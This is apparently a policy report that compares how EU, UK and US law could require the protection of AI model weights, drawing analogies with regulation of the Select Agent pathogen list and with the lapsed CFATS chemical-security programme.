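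A developer that sells access to a model online may also count as a cloud provider, and would then have to protect the same servers under both laws. In most cases this should add little burden, because the same access controls would help satisfy both regulators. The bigger weakness is that NIS2 protects services the economy depends on, and storing something dangerous does not subject a data centre to stricter requirements. Most small companies are exempt, and each country decides whether to include its universities.

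The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident affecting a product's security, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. The main product requirements apply from December 2027. A theft of weights would trigger the reporting rule only if it also affected a product's security, for instance if the intruder tampered with an app. A single break-in could then require reports to the AI Office, a national cyber authority and the product-security platform, each with its own deadline.

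### Britain's regulators by sector

The British government says existing regulators should handle AI within their own fields. At least 13 of them have some responsibility for it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. They include Ofcom, which regulates communications, and the Information Commission, which regulates data protection. Their powers apply mainly to how businesses use AI. Ofcom, the data protection regulator and the equality regulator told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that they could not refuse or approve an AI product before its release.

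The UK also divides oversight of cyber security by sector. The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some online services, such as cloud computing. Each sector has its own authority. Ofgem shares responsibility for energy with a government department, while the data protection regulator oversees cloud services. The government kept the scope narrow deliberately, telling MPs in a debate carried by Westminster Brief, "We regulate only where we must." The regulations do not cover AI developers as such, though a developer that also runs a cloud service may be covered.

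The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October 2026, would extend regulation to data centres, with Ofcom as the main regulator. It would cover data centres with a rated computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the operator uses the site only for its own needs, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

These power thresholds are a poor guide to where dangerous weights are, though they make sense for preventing outages, because a bigger site usually supports more important services. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, so a developer could run several hundred such servers in its own facility without reaching 10 megawatts. Storing a copy of the weights takes far less power than running the model.

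The bill could also subject a cloud company's own data centres to two regulators, because they might count as both a cloud service and a data centre service. Microsoft has asked Parliament to exclude such sites from the data centre rules. Without that change, both regulators could ask for evidence about the same locks and networks, while neither regulated a developer's smaller facility.

Regulators would also gain the power to designate critical suppliers to essential services, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. An AI developer could conceivably be designated if enough hospitals relied on its model. But the test is whether disruption to the supplier would significantly affect the economy or daily life. Copying the weights leaves the service running normally, so the designation would be based on the risk of disruption rather than theft.

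### Advice without enforcement

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, issued in January 2025, has 13 principles for developers and the organisations that run AI systems. Under the code, they should keep track of their assets, secure their infrastructure and give confidential model weights proportionate protection. It does not set a security level or identify which attackers to stop. The code is voluntary, and unlike the EU's Code it has no binding duty behind it, so a company that ignores it doesn't have to prove that its own approach is adequate.

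The government's deepest expertise is at the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. Developers have voluntarily given it access to major models before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes it as internationally recognised and notes that it "is not a regulator". *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as keeping Britain informed about American and Chinese developments, but in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If the institute found that a developer's weights were badly protected, it could advise the company and tell ministers, but it could not order a fix. Enforcement powers might reduce the institute's voluntary access to models, which is a reason to give those powers to a different body.

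### Who could compel a British developer

No British authority has a general power to make a developer protect its weights. Several could do so in particular circumstances, some of them only if the bill becomes law.

| Body | When it could require security | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commission | The developer runs a cloud service, or its weights contain personal data | Dangerous models with neither feature |
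| Ofcom, under the bill | The weights are in a large enough data centre | Copies at smaller sites |
| Financial regulators | The Treasury has designated the developer as critical to finance | Everything except its services to financial firms |
| Ministers, under investment-screening law | Someone is buying a stake in the developer or its technology | Developers that nobody is buying into |
| Government customers | A contract includes security terms | Copies outside the contract |

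It is unclear whether data protection law covers model weights, because experts disagree about whether weights contain personal data. Even if it does, it requires security in proportion to the risk to the people described in the data, so a model would get no extra protection for being able to help make a weapon. Financial regulation is also narrow. According to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, regulators oversee only the specific services that a designated company provides to the financial sector.

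The bill would also let ministers give binding directions to regulated companies on national security grounds. This might be the most useful power in an emergency, since ministers could order a data centre operator to protect a particular model after a warning from the intelligence services. But the bill would not cover a developer outside its listed categories.

A later amendment could go further. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government proposed new powers to help it understand AI cyber security incidents and prevent them from recurring, with details to follow in secondary legislation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith 2026), a critical comment piece, describes a new clause from about the same time that would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies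 anywhere in the world. If Smith is right, the clause could give Britain its first general power to examine a developer's security. The later regulations would largely determine whether it covers a quiet theft of weights as well as attacks by AI agents.

For now, the European Commission may have the clearest authority of any regulator over a British developer's weights. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google sells its models in the EU, so the Commission can ask Google how it protects them and fine it if the protection is inadequate. The UK's AI Security Institute can only ask for voluntary cooperation. The Commission would not have these powers over a British developer that sold nothing in the EU.

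### The case for one British regulator

On 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), with many regulators but no single body to coordinate them. The committee wants an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". The new body could test systems before release and withdraw risky ones.

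The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions influenced by AI. Several regulators had told it that existing equality and data protection law could largely handle such harms, and that they lacked money rather than powers. The equality regulator's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. These regulators preferred a coordinating body to a single regulator because they thought specialists should oversee AI in their own fields. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, similarly object that a central body could lack the knowledge to judge AI in fields as different as health care and legal services.

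Judging whether a diagnostic tool is safe takes medical knowledge, which is a good argument against having one regulator for every use of AI. The argument is much weaker for weight security, because judging whether a spy could copy a model takes the same security expertise whether its customers are hospitals or law firms. More money for existing regulators would not solve the problem either, since there is no general duty to protect weights that any of them could enforce.

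On 18 November, the Commons business committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and stop a release. The safeguards would also apply during development, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee identified ten gaps in British law, including weak controls on internal use and no mandatory incident reporting. Theft of weights is not among them, although the proposed regulator could presumably use its powers to examine it.

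The government has not accepted either plan. Its reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November, but campaigners complained in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, that they had not yet seen it. According to another edition of Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the reply did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal footing for the institute. The government said only that it would keep the current framework under review.

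Ministers have not ruled out new laws. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the measures he announced did not oblige AI developers to do anything, and that even the incident reporting being considered might apply only to victims.

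Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since placed more emphasis on international agreement. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and asked developers to be transparent and work with the institute. He also wants the G20 countries to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and that AI should be kept from "bad actors". The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Those standards could include a security level for weights, which British guidance has never had, but without legislation a developer in London could still ignore it.

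## Dangerous pathogens and biological AI models

American law regulates dangerous pathogens according to the hazard they pose. A laboratory that keeps anthrax bacteria must register with the government and control access to them, whether it belongs to a university, a company or the Army. No equivalent regime covers AI models that could help someone design a virus, and many of these models are free to download. The European Union's security duty covers only general-purpose models, and Britain's cyber rules depend on the holder's line of business.

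### One list and two agencies

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates the possession, use and transfer of 63 "select agents and toxins", including the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. According to the program's website, 230 organisations were registered in 2024. When choosing human pathogens for the list, officials consider how badly each one harms people, how contagious it is and whether vaccines or treatments exist. They must review the list at least every two years.

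A registered laboratory must appoint a compliance official, write a security plan and pass an inspection to get a certificate, which lasts up to three years. The FBI vets everyone who will have access. The laboratory must promptly report any theft, loss or release, whereas the state AI laws generally require a report only after a theft of weights has injured someone. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and violations can lead to suspension, fines or prosecution. Since 2012, stricter security rules have also applied to "Tier 1" agents, the ones that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse.

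Congress built this regime in stages. In 1995 police arrested a microbiologist who had bought plague bacteria by mail order and lied about his reasons. A 1996 law regulated transfers of dangerous agents, but a laboratory did not have to register if it already had an agent and never transferred it. Congress extended the rules to possession only after the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people. Like the 1996 law, export controls on AI weights still regulate transfers but not possession.

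The expanded program has two regulators. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles agents that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) handles those that threaten animals and plants. Anthrax bacteria can kill both people and livestock, so both agencies have authority over them. A laboratory that wants to work with such "overlap agents" can register with either one. Under archived guidance from the Federal Select Agent Program, applicants were to submit their forms to either agency, "but not both", and the agency that takes the application leads the inspections.

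This arrangement avoids much of the duplication that overlapping oversight would otherwise cause. It also does well at requiring equal protection for equal hazards. Two anthrax laboratories with different lead agencies use the same list and follow closely matched regulations, so they should have to meet the same security requirements.

### Coordination and independence

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the program fragmented in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) because the law splits responsibility for it between the two agencies. The agencies had dealt with earlier complaints about duplicate inspections, but they still had no joint strategic plan or shared assessment of the staff and training they needed.

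The program also lacked independence. CDC and APHIS run laboratories that handle select agents, so each partly regulated itself. They tried to solve this by inspecting each other. Under a 2012 agreement, APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and a 2015 amendment gave CDC the lead at laboratories owned by the Agriculture Department. APHIS still led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories later that year. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment.

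Having two regulators contributed to the problem but also helped fix it, because a single agency with its own laboratories would have had no other agency to swap with. Britain instead avoids the conflict by giving the job to an independent health and safety agency.

GAO made 11 recommendations and now lists all of them as implemented. The agencies adopted a joint procedure for inspecting each other's laboratories in December 2017, commissioned an outside review of their independence and set up shared training for inspectors. They made these changes without merging, but only in response to an outside audit 15 years after Congress had divided the work.

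Equal duties do not guarantee good security, either. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years, though no one fell ill.

Some of the experts GAO consulted thought inspectors spent too much time counting vials. A thief could take a little material from a vial and grow more of it without changing the count. In this respect, pathogens are more like model weights, which can be copied without removing the original, than like drums of chemicals. The program has had no confirmed theft from a registered laboratory since 2003, but a theft of this kind might have gone undetected.

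### Who develops and holds biological models

Biological AI models learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, described several types in written testimony to Congress (2025), including genomic language models, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Researchers use biological models to study disease and design drugs, and nearly all of this work is harmless.

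Universities, non-profit institutes and companies all develop biological AI models, and they differ in what they release. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, developed the genomic model Evo 2 with university and industry partners and published its weights. EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, published a small version of its protein model ESM3 but kept the largest one private. Google DeepMind lets academics apply for the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. A university can therefore be a developer, an approved holder of another developer's weights, or one of an unknown number of places that have downloaded public weights.

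Even the largest biological models use much less training compute than leading chatbots. The figures for the two models below are approximate.

| Model or legal threshold | Training operations |
|---|---|
| 2023 executive order, biological models | 10²³ |
| ESM3, largest version | 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10²⁶ |

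Evo 2 would need about 50 times as much compute to reach the state threshold. Both the state and EU rules also require a model to be general-purpose, and Evo 2 probably would not qualify because it produces DNA sequences.

President Biden's 2023 executive order avoided both problems by setting a separate threshold for biological models, at one thousandth of its general threshold. The largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 exceed the biological threshold.

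The order's duty to report on weight security was limited even before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The duty applied to "companies", while a neighbouring clause about computing clusters also named individuals and other organisations, so a university could have argued that it did not have to report its models. Many specialised models also fall below the reporting threshold of 10²³ operations. Still, the duty was the only federal measure that singled out large biological models, and the current administration has not replaced the threshold.

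### Safeguards on the models

Few biological models have any safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any. Many of the tools could do little harm, so this is less worrying than it sounds. But RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in their highest category for potential misuse. Of those 13, 8 were fully open. The ratings depend on expert judgement, but they suggest that developers don't reliably keep the riskier tools private.

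The usual safeguards would not transfer well to biological models. A chatbot's developer can train it to refuse a dangerous request, but a model that completes DNA sequences has no information about why a user wants one, so a thief may have no refusals to remove. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that outside controls must therefore provide most of the protection, including limits on who can get the model, its weights and its training data.

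The teams behind ESM3 and Evo 2 tried to make their models safer by excluding some viral data from training, and both models then did worse on tasks involving the missing viruses, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). But some of the same authors found that further training on the excluded kind of data improved Evo 2's predictions about human viruses. Anyone with the weights, the data and enough skill can partly undo the safeguard, so it works best if at least one of these stays out of reach.

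### What the models add to biological risk

The best public evidence that AI can design a working virus comes from viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Wain-Hobson reports in *Academics, it’s so simple. Do no harm* that researchers built 285 AI-designed genomes, 16 of which were viable. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) treats such work as a reason to build several layers of defence before the technology can produce weapons.

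Wain-Hobson, a virologist, is more sceptical. He points out that the designers had thousands of related genomes to learn from, while there is very little data on what makes an animal virus spread between people. He also thinks luck played a part in the successes. But he doesn't defend risky virology, and part of his point is that scientists have been making dangerous changes to viruses for years without AI.

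Both can be right, because a 6% success rate is poor for a scientist's prediction but may be good enough for someone who can test many designs. Testing still takes a laboratory, materials and skill, and a result for viruses that infect bacteria is weak evidence about viruses that infect humans. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* judged that easily designing novel organisms was considerably beyond the most advanced AI systems of its time, though perhaps closer than it seemed.

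General-purpose models may pose more risk when combined with biological ones. An AI agent can connect a language model to biological databases, design software and laboratory equipment, so a user may need less expertise to operate a specialised tool. Pannu's testimony also describes a test in which code written by AI models ran successfully in a real laboratory. If agents make specialised tools easier to use, a biological model that seemed safe when it was published could later become more dangerous without any change to its weights.

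The evidence supports restricting a small group of models and data more strongly than restricting biological AI as a whole, but it does not yet show which models belong in that group. The select agent list is easier to write than a list of restricted models because scientists have seen what anthrax and smallpox do.

### Managed access to models

The main alternative to publishing a risky model is managed access, in which the developer lets only vetted users work with it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, proposed a plan for this in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), based on interviews with more than 20 experts. The plan would apply stricter access rules to riskier models and leave the rest open. NTI wants funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who follow the procedures, because vetting users and hosting a model cost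 more than posting a file.

The plan is at an early stage. Yassif, a senior adviser at NTI, wrote after the plan's publication that NTI still had to define the risk tiers and develop a platform to demonstrate the approach. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, intends to use managed access, cybersecurity and data controls for an AI system of its own.

Managed access also makes weight security more important. If users work with a model only through a website, the host's copy becomes worth stealing, and anyone who steals it bypasses the vetting. If approved users download the weights instead, every approved laboratory has a copy that could be stolen. NTI's framework is voluntary, so neither the host nor the laboratories would have a legal duty to secure the weights unless a contract or grant imposed one.

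Others have asked for compulsory rules. A 2024 proposal in *Science*, described by ScienceBlog, called for national laws on advanced biological models, including oversight of the release of their weights.

Many scientists dislike closed models because they can't check or build on them. In 2024, hundreds of researchers signed an open letter of complaint after *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the model's code. Google DeepMind later released the code and offered academics the weights. Vetting could also favour well-known universities in rich countries over small laboratories elsewhere, even though those laboratories may be closer to the next outbreak. NTI acknowledges that vetting can conflict with equitable access and thinks developers can balance the two, but only with effort.

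### Managed access to data

Restricting data might harm open science less than restricting models, because more models could circulate freely. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest, BDL-0, would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. The levels rise with how much a model might learn from the data about dangerous properties of viruses, up to BDL-4, which would cover data on altered viruses with pandemic potential.

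For the two highest levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing facility instead of taking the data away. Hospitals and health researchers already use such facilities for patient records. The facility would block the export of raw weights from any model trained there on high-hazard data. Of the proposals for biological AI, this comes closest to a hazard-based rule for weight security, because it would restrict a model based on what it had learned, regardless of who trained it.

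The plan covers only new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. It would also lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a major outbreak. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a similar approach in *Science* in February, arguing that scientists already accept limits on access to private medical data.

That comparison also draws objections. Scientists have complained that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees that control access to human genetic data can take months, make decisions that seem arbitrary and offer little chance of appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. They also want an independent Pathogen Data Board, partly because NIH funds much of the research it would oversee.

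A harder problem is that the levels may not measure the right thing. They are based on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for dangerous design, but some models predict such traits from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from public sequences, restricting access to new measurements will achieve less. Bloomfield and colleagues also criticise earlier US policies as vague for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They expect the board to replace it with precise rules, which would leave the board with most of the work of defining the levels.

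### Whether anyone can make a university secure its weights

The White House had an opportunity to address biological models in July 2026, when it replaced the government's policy on risky pathogen research. The new policy bans several kinds of experiment that make pathogens more dangerous. It judges research by its possible consequences rather than by whether the pathogen is on a short list, according to the health department's summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*. This approach could cover a new virus that is not on any list, but possible consequences are harder to define than a list of pathogens. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion.

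Work done entirely on computers is mostly outside the policy. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* says the policy applies when researchers plan to create or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computational work. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson adds that purely computational research is acceptable unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". A university could therefore train a model to design viruses and publish its weights, and the policy would apply only once someone proposed to make one of the designs. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), but monitoring does not require anyone to protect model weights.

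No other federal agency appears to have a general power to make a university secure a biological model because the model is dangerous. The Select Agent Program regulates organisms, toxins and some genetic material, but not software related to them. Export controls don't cover domestic storage, and the security terms of defence contracts don't apply to research meant for publication, which includes much university research.

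Suppose a university keeps a Tier 1 virus and trains a model on measurements of it. A researcher needs FBI clearance to access the virus, and the university must report a missing vial. The same researcher can post the model's weights on a public website without clearance. If the university keeps the weights private, it decides how well to protect them and need not tell the government if someone steals them.

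Research funders have the best chance of changing this without a new law, because they can attach security conditions to grants. NIH already does something similar for privacy. Since January 2025, researchers who receive controlled human genetic data have had to attest that their computers meet NIST's Special Publication 800-171, the standard that defence contractors follow. NIH also restricts the sharing of generative AI models trained on those data, because the models can reveal parts of the data. No comparable rule protects models that could help someone alter a virus.

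However, grant conditions would not bind a company that takes no federal money. Bloomfield and colleagues identify the same gap in older US rules on laboratory safety and risky research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) proposed that Congress extend federal oversight of dual-use research, meaning work that could help or harm, to computational studies and the private sector. If such a law covered how the resulting models are stored, a university and a company with the same dangerous weights could be required to protect them equally, as they already are when they hold the same virus.

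## US chemical plants: one hazard list with sector exemptions

The Select Agent Program covers every kind of laboratory that keeps a listed pathogen. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began to regulate dangerous chemicals in a similar way, through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). CFATS used one list of substances and imposed security duties on sites that held enough of them. But Congress exempted several sectors, so some sites had weaker duties than others that stored the same chemicals. The program ran until July 2023, when Congress let its legal authority expire.

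### From a chemical to a security plan

The CFATS list had 322 "chemicals of interest". Each had at least one threshold quantity, which depended on how an attacker might use the chemical. Chlorine, a toxic gas that waterworks use as a disinfectant, had two because an attacker could rupture a tank and let the gas drift over the neighbourhood, or steal some and release it elsewhere. The thresholds were 2,500 pounds for release and 500 pounds for theft, according to a fact sheet from CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency, which ran CFATS. The lower figure for theft makes sense, because a thief can take a small amount to a crowded place.

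A site that reached a threshold went through four steps:

1. **Report.** The site filled in an online survey, the Top-Screen, giving its location, its chemicals and how it stored them.
2. **Tier.** CISA estimated the risk and either required nothing more or placed the site in one of four high-risk tiers.
3. **Plan.** A high-risk site sent CISA an assessment of its weaknesses and a security plan.
4. **Inspection.** CISA inspected the site before approving the plan and returned later to check compliance. It could fine a site or order it to stop operating.

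About 48,000 sites had reported by the end of 2019, and CISA rated roughly 3,300 of them high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021). Food factories, warehouses and universities had to report, as well as chemical plants. The screening therefore gave officials a list of who held dangerous chemicals without requiring a security plan from about 93% of those holders.

CISA judged each plan against 18 performance standards, which covered topics such as fences and access control, theft, sabotage by insiders, cyberattacks, background checks, training, incident reports and extra precautions when the threat rises. The standards set goals and let each site choose how to meet them. A perimeter fence might suit a refinery but would make little sense for a university. Industry groups liked this flexibility, although one complained to GAO that CISA's ten regional offices sometimes interpreted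 the requirements differently.

### The exempt facilities

Congress rewrote the program's legal basis in the *Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2014* and left five kinds of facility exempt. Exempt facilities did not have to complete the Top-Screen, however much of a listed chemical they held.

| Exempt facility | Who oversees it | Oversight of chemical security |
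|---|---|---|
| Public water systems | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Larger systems assess their own risks; some also need accident plans |
| Wastewater treatment works | EPA | Some need accident plans |
| Ports and waterfront sites under maritime security law | Coast Guard | Approved security plans and yearly inspections |
| Nuclear sites | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or a state under an agreement with it | The nuclear regulator's own rules |
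| Sites owned or operated by the Defense or Energy Department | The department | The department's own rules |

The port exemption did little harm. DHS had based CFATS on the Coast Guard's program, and GAO found that the Coast Guard's requirements broadly matched all 18 CFATS standards. DHS and the Coast Guard also agreed on how to divide four sites that both regulated, generally along a physical boundary such as a road. Exempting sites that another regulator holds to similar security requirements avoids duplicate inspections without leaving a gap.

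The water exemption was different because EPA's Risk Management Program deals with accidental releases, and EPA officials told GAO they had not designed it to prevent crime. A separate 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risk of deliberate attack, but EPA does not review the assessments. The law does not cover wastewater plants.

### The same chlorine at two sites

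Suppose a chemical plant and a waterworks each stored 3,000 pounds of chlorine in portable cylinders in 2022, when CFATS was in force. CISA had rated the plant high-risk, and the waterworks served a town of 50,000 people. Both had to prepare accident plans for EPA because they held more than 2,500 pounds, but their security duties differed.

| | Chemical plant | Waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk of attack | Sent its assessment to CISA | Certified to EPA that it had done one |
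| Security measures | CISA approved and inspected them | Listed in an emergency plan that EPA did not verify |
| Cybersecurity | Had to deter cyber sabotage | Had to assess the risk and plan for it |
| Background checks on staff | Required | Not required |
| Security training | Required | Not required |
| Response to a new or higher threat | Had to strengthen security | No specific duty |

A thief could have done equal damage with either stock. Yet the plant had to check whether employees with access had terrorist ties, while the waterworks could give a new employee access without any check. If both sites had stored only 1,000 pounds, the plant would still have had to report to CISA because that amount is over the theft threshold. The waterworks would have been below EPA's threshold for accident plans, so of its two duties, only the general risk assessment would have remained.

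Ordering a waterworks to stop operating could cut off a town's drinking water, which is a reason to give waterworks different penalties but not weaker security. In 2010 DHS told Congress that EPA could lead on water security while using CFATS tools, adjusted where necessary, to keep the standards consistent. Waterworks would then have kept their own regulator but still had to stop the same attackers as chemical plants.

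### What GAO found in 2021

GAO compared CFATS with eight other federal programs on chemical safety or security. DHS and EPA each ran three, and the Transportation Department and ATF, the federal explosives bureau, each ran one. Three analysts independently checked each program's rules and guidance against the 18 CFATS standards and found that every program broadly matched at least ten.

The auditors then tried to count the sites under more than one program by matching names and addresses. They found at least 550 of the 3,300 high-risk sites in another program's records, but the true number was hard to establish because the records were inconsistent. For example, one agency might list a company as "XYZ" and another as "XYZ, Inc." When the agencies later built a joint process for matching their records, they identified more than 2,000 such sites, according to GAO.

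The overlap created more extra work for some companies than for others. CFATS let companies reuse work they had done for other regulators, and some satisfied CISA by describing what they already did for ATF. But CISA had never published a list of what it would accept. One company said it had to write a new security plan for CFATS even though its Transportation Department plan had the same contents. GAO interviewed only six site operators, so the evidence on this point is thin. DHS replied that GAO had overestimated the overlap and underestimated how much reuse reduced it.

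The gap was at water sites, where GAO counted at least 1,100 drinking-water and 500 wastewater facilities with enough of a listed chemical to reach a CFATS release threshold. The total was probably higher, because the count left out sites that reached only the lower theft thresholds. Water industry groups said that applying CFATS to them would duplicate EPA's rules and that a voluntary industry standard covered the remaining topics. EPA officials said the standard was less comprehensive than CFATS and that it was unclear how many sites followed it.

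GAO made seven recommendations:

- DHS, EPA, ATF and the Transportation Department should each set up a continuing process to identify sites under several programs (four recommendations).
- CISA should publish a list of work that companies could reuse.
- CISA and EPA should each help assess the water gap and, if it was real, propose legislation (two recommendations).

DHS and the Transportation Department agreed with the recommendations made to them, while ATF took no position. EPA accepted the recommendation on overlap but rejected the one on water, saying that officials had already told Congress about the gap and that writing legislation was Congress's job. EPA reversed its position on the water recommendation in August 2021.

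GAO now lists all seven recommendations as implemented, but that overstates what was done about water. In October 2022, experts from both agencies concluded that the gap existed, 12 years after senior officials had described it to Congress. The agencies then chose voluntary outreach and information sharing instead of proposing a law. Earlier outreach was poorly targeted. Of the 389 voluntary assessments DHS carried out at water facilities between 2017 and 2020, GAO could link only about 65 to sites with threshold quantities of dangerous chemicals.

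The agencies had more success reducing duplication. CISA published its list of reusable work in October 2022, but companies could use it for only nine months before the program ended.

### Results and faults

The effect of CFATS on the risk of an attack is hard to measure. According to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*, DHS said that facilities had increased their security measures by almost 60% under the program. But DHS ran the program, and a count of measures does not show how many attackers they would stop. Terrorist attacks on American chemical plants are also too rare for a before-and-after comparison to reveal much.

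The background checks produced more concrete results. Facilities could send CISA the names of people who had or wanted access to dangerous chemicals, and CISA compared them with the government's terrorist watchlist. CISA says the checks identified more than ten people with possible terrorist ties over the life of the program. By 2023 it was checking about 9,000 names a month, so matches were very rare, though even one could have been very important.

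In 2020 GAO found that CISA had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities in more than ten years and had no routine process for reviewing it. In that time, attackers had learned new techniques and plants had connected more of their equipment to networks. GAO also recommended that CISA keep reliable records of its inspectors' cyber expertise, evaluate their training and plan for the staff it needed. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that DHS agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations.

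Three years later, Brian Harrell, a former DHS official, thought CFATS was useful but said its cyber standards were still "lackluster" and that it gave too little attention to insiders and drones. In HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*, he blamed these faults on a habit of renewing the program unchanged and promising to modernise it later. He also questioned whether the results justified its cost of about $1 billion.

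### The 2023 lapse

Congress had never made CFATS permanent, and its latest extension ran to 27 July 2023. On 25 July, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years, according to the compliance company 3E. Chemical industry groups also wanted the program to continue. But the Senate left for its summer recess without passing the bill.

Some members of Congress had objected to the program's compliance costs, doubted its effectiveness and complained that it overlapped with other federal rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*. The overlap therefore wasted companies' time and gave critics a reason to oppose the only federal program devoted entirely to protecting chemical facilities from attack.

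When the rule lapsed, CISA immediately lost the power to make sites report their chemicals, to inspect the sites and to enforce their security plans, as its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* explains. Its roughly 100 inspectors turned to a voluntary program, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. After four months, CISA estimated that facilities had made access decisions about 36,000 employees without a check against the terrorist watchlist.

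Congress does not appear to have revived the program. In September 2025 CISA was still telling facilities that it would follow up "if CFATS is reauthorized". The regulation was still in the online Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, but CISA can't enforce it without a statute.

The lapse reversed the chlorine example in one respect. The waterworks must still assess the risk of a deliberate attack, because that duty comes from a different law. The chemical plant still needs an accident plan, but it generally has no federal duty to protect its stored chlorine from thieves. Transport security rules may apply when it ships some. The Coast Guard's rules for ports also survived. Separate laws made the system inconsistent, but they meant that one missed Senate vote did not end security requirements everywhere.

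### What would work for model weights

Much of the CFATS procedure could apply to AI models. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) proposes several options, and under the strictest, developers would follow nearly the same steps, from registration to inspection. The duty to report may be the most useful feature to adopt. It applied to anyone outside the exempt sectors who held enough of a listed chemical. A similar rule for weights could include the cloud hosts, contractors and universities that most current rules don't cover, and would give officials a list of copies. That list would need strong protection, since a thief could use it to find the weights.

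Performance standards would also suit model weights, but they would have to focus mainly on cybersecurity. Cybersecurity was one of 18 CFATS standards, and CISA neglected its guidance for it. Guidance that went ten years without an update would be nearly useless against a modern intrusion.

The chemical list is the hardest part of this system to apply to AI models. Chlorine has the same properties at every site, and an inspector can identify and weigh it. Regulators have no comparable list of dangerous AI capabilities, experts disagree about how to test for them, and training compute is only a rough proxy for them. A developer can also make a model more dangerous with further training. DHS used much the same chemical list for 16 years, but a list of hazardous models might be out of date within months.

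Quantity thresholds don't work for weights either. A site with 400 pounds of chlorine was below both CFATS thresholds and posed less danger than one with 4,000 pounds. But a thief needs only one complete copy of a model, so the threshold would have to be a single copy.

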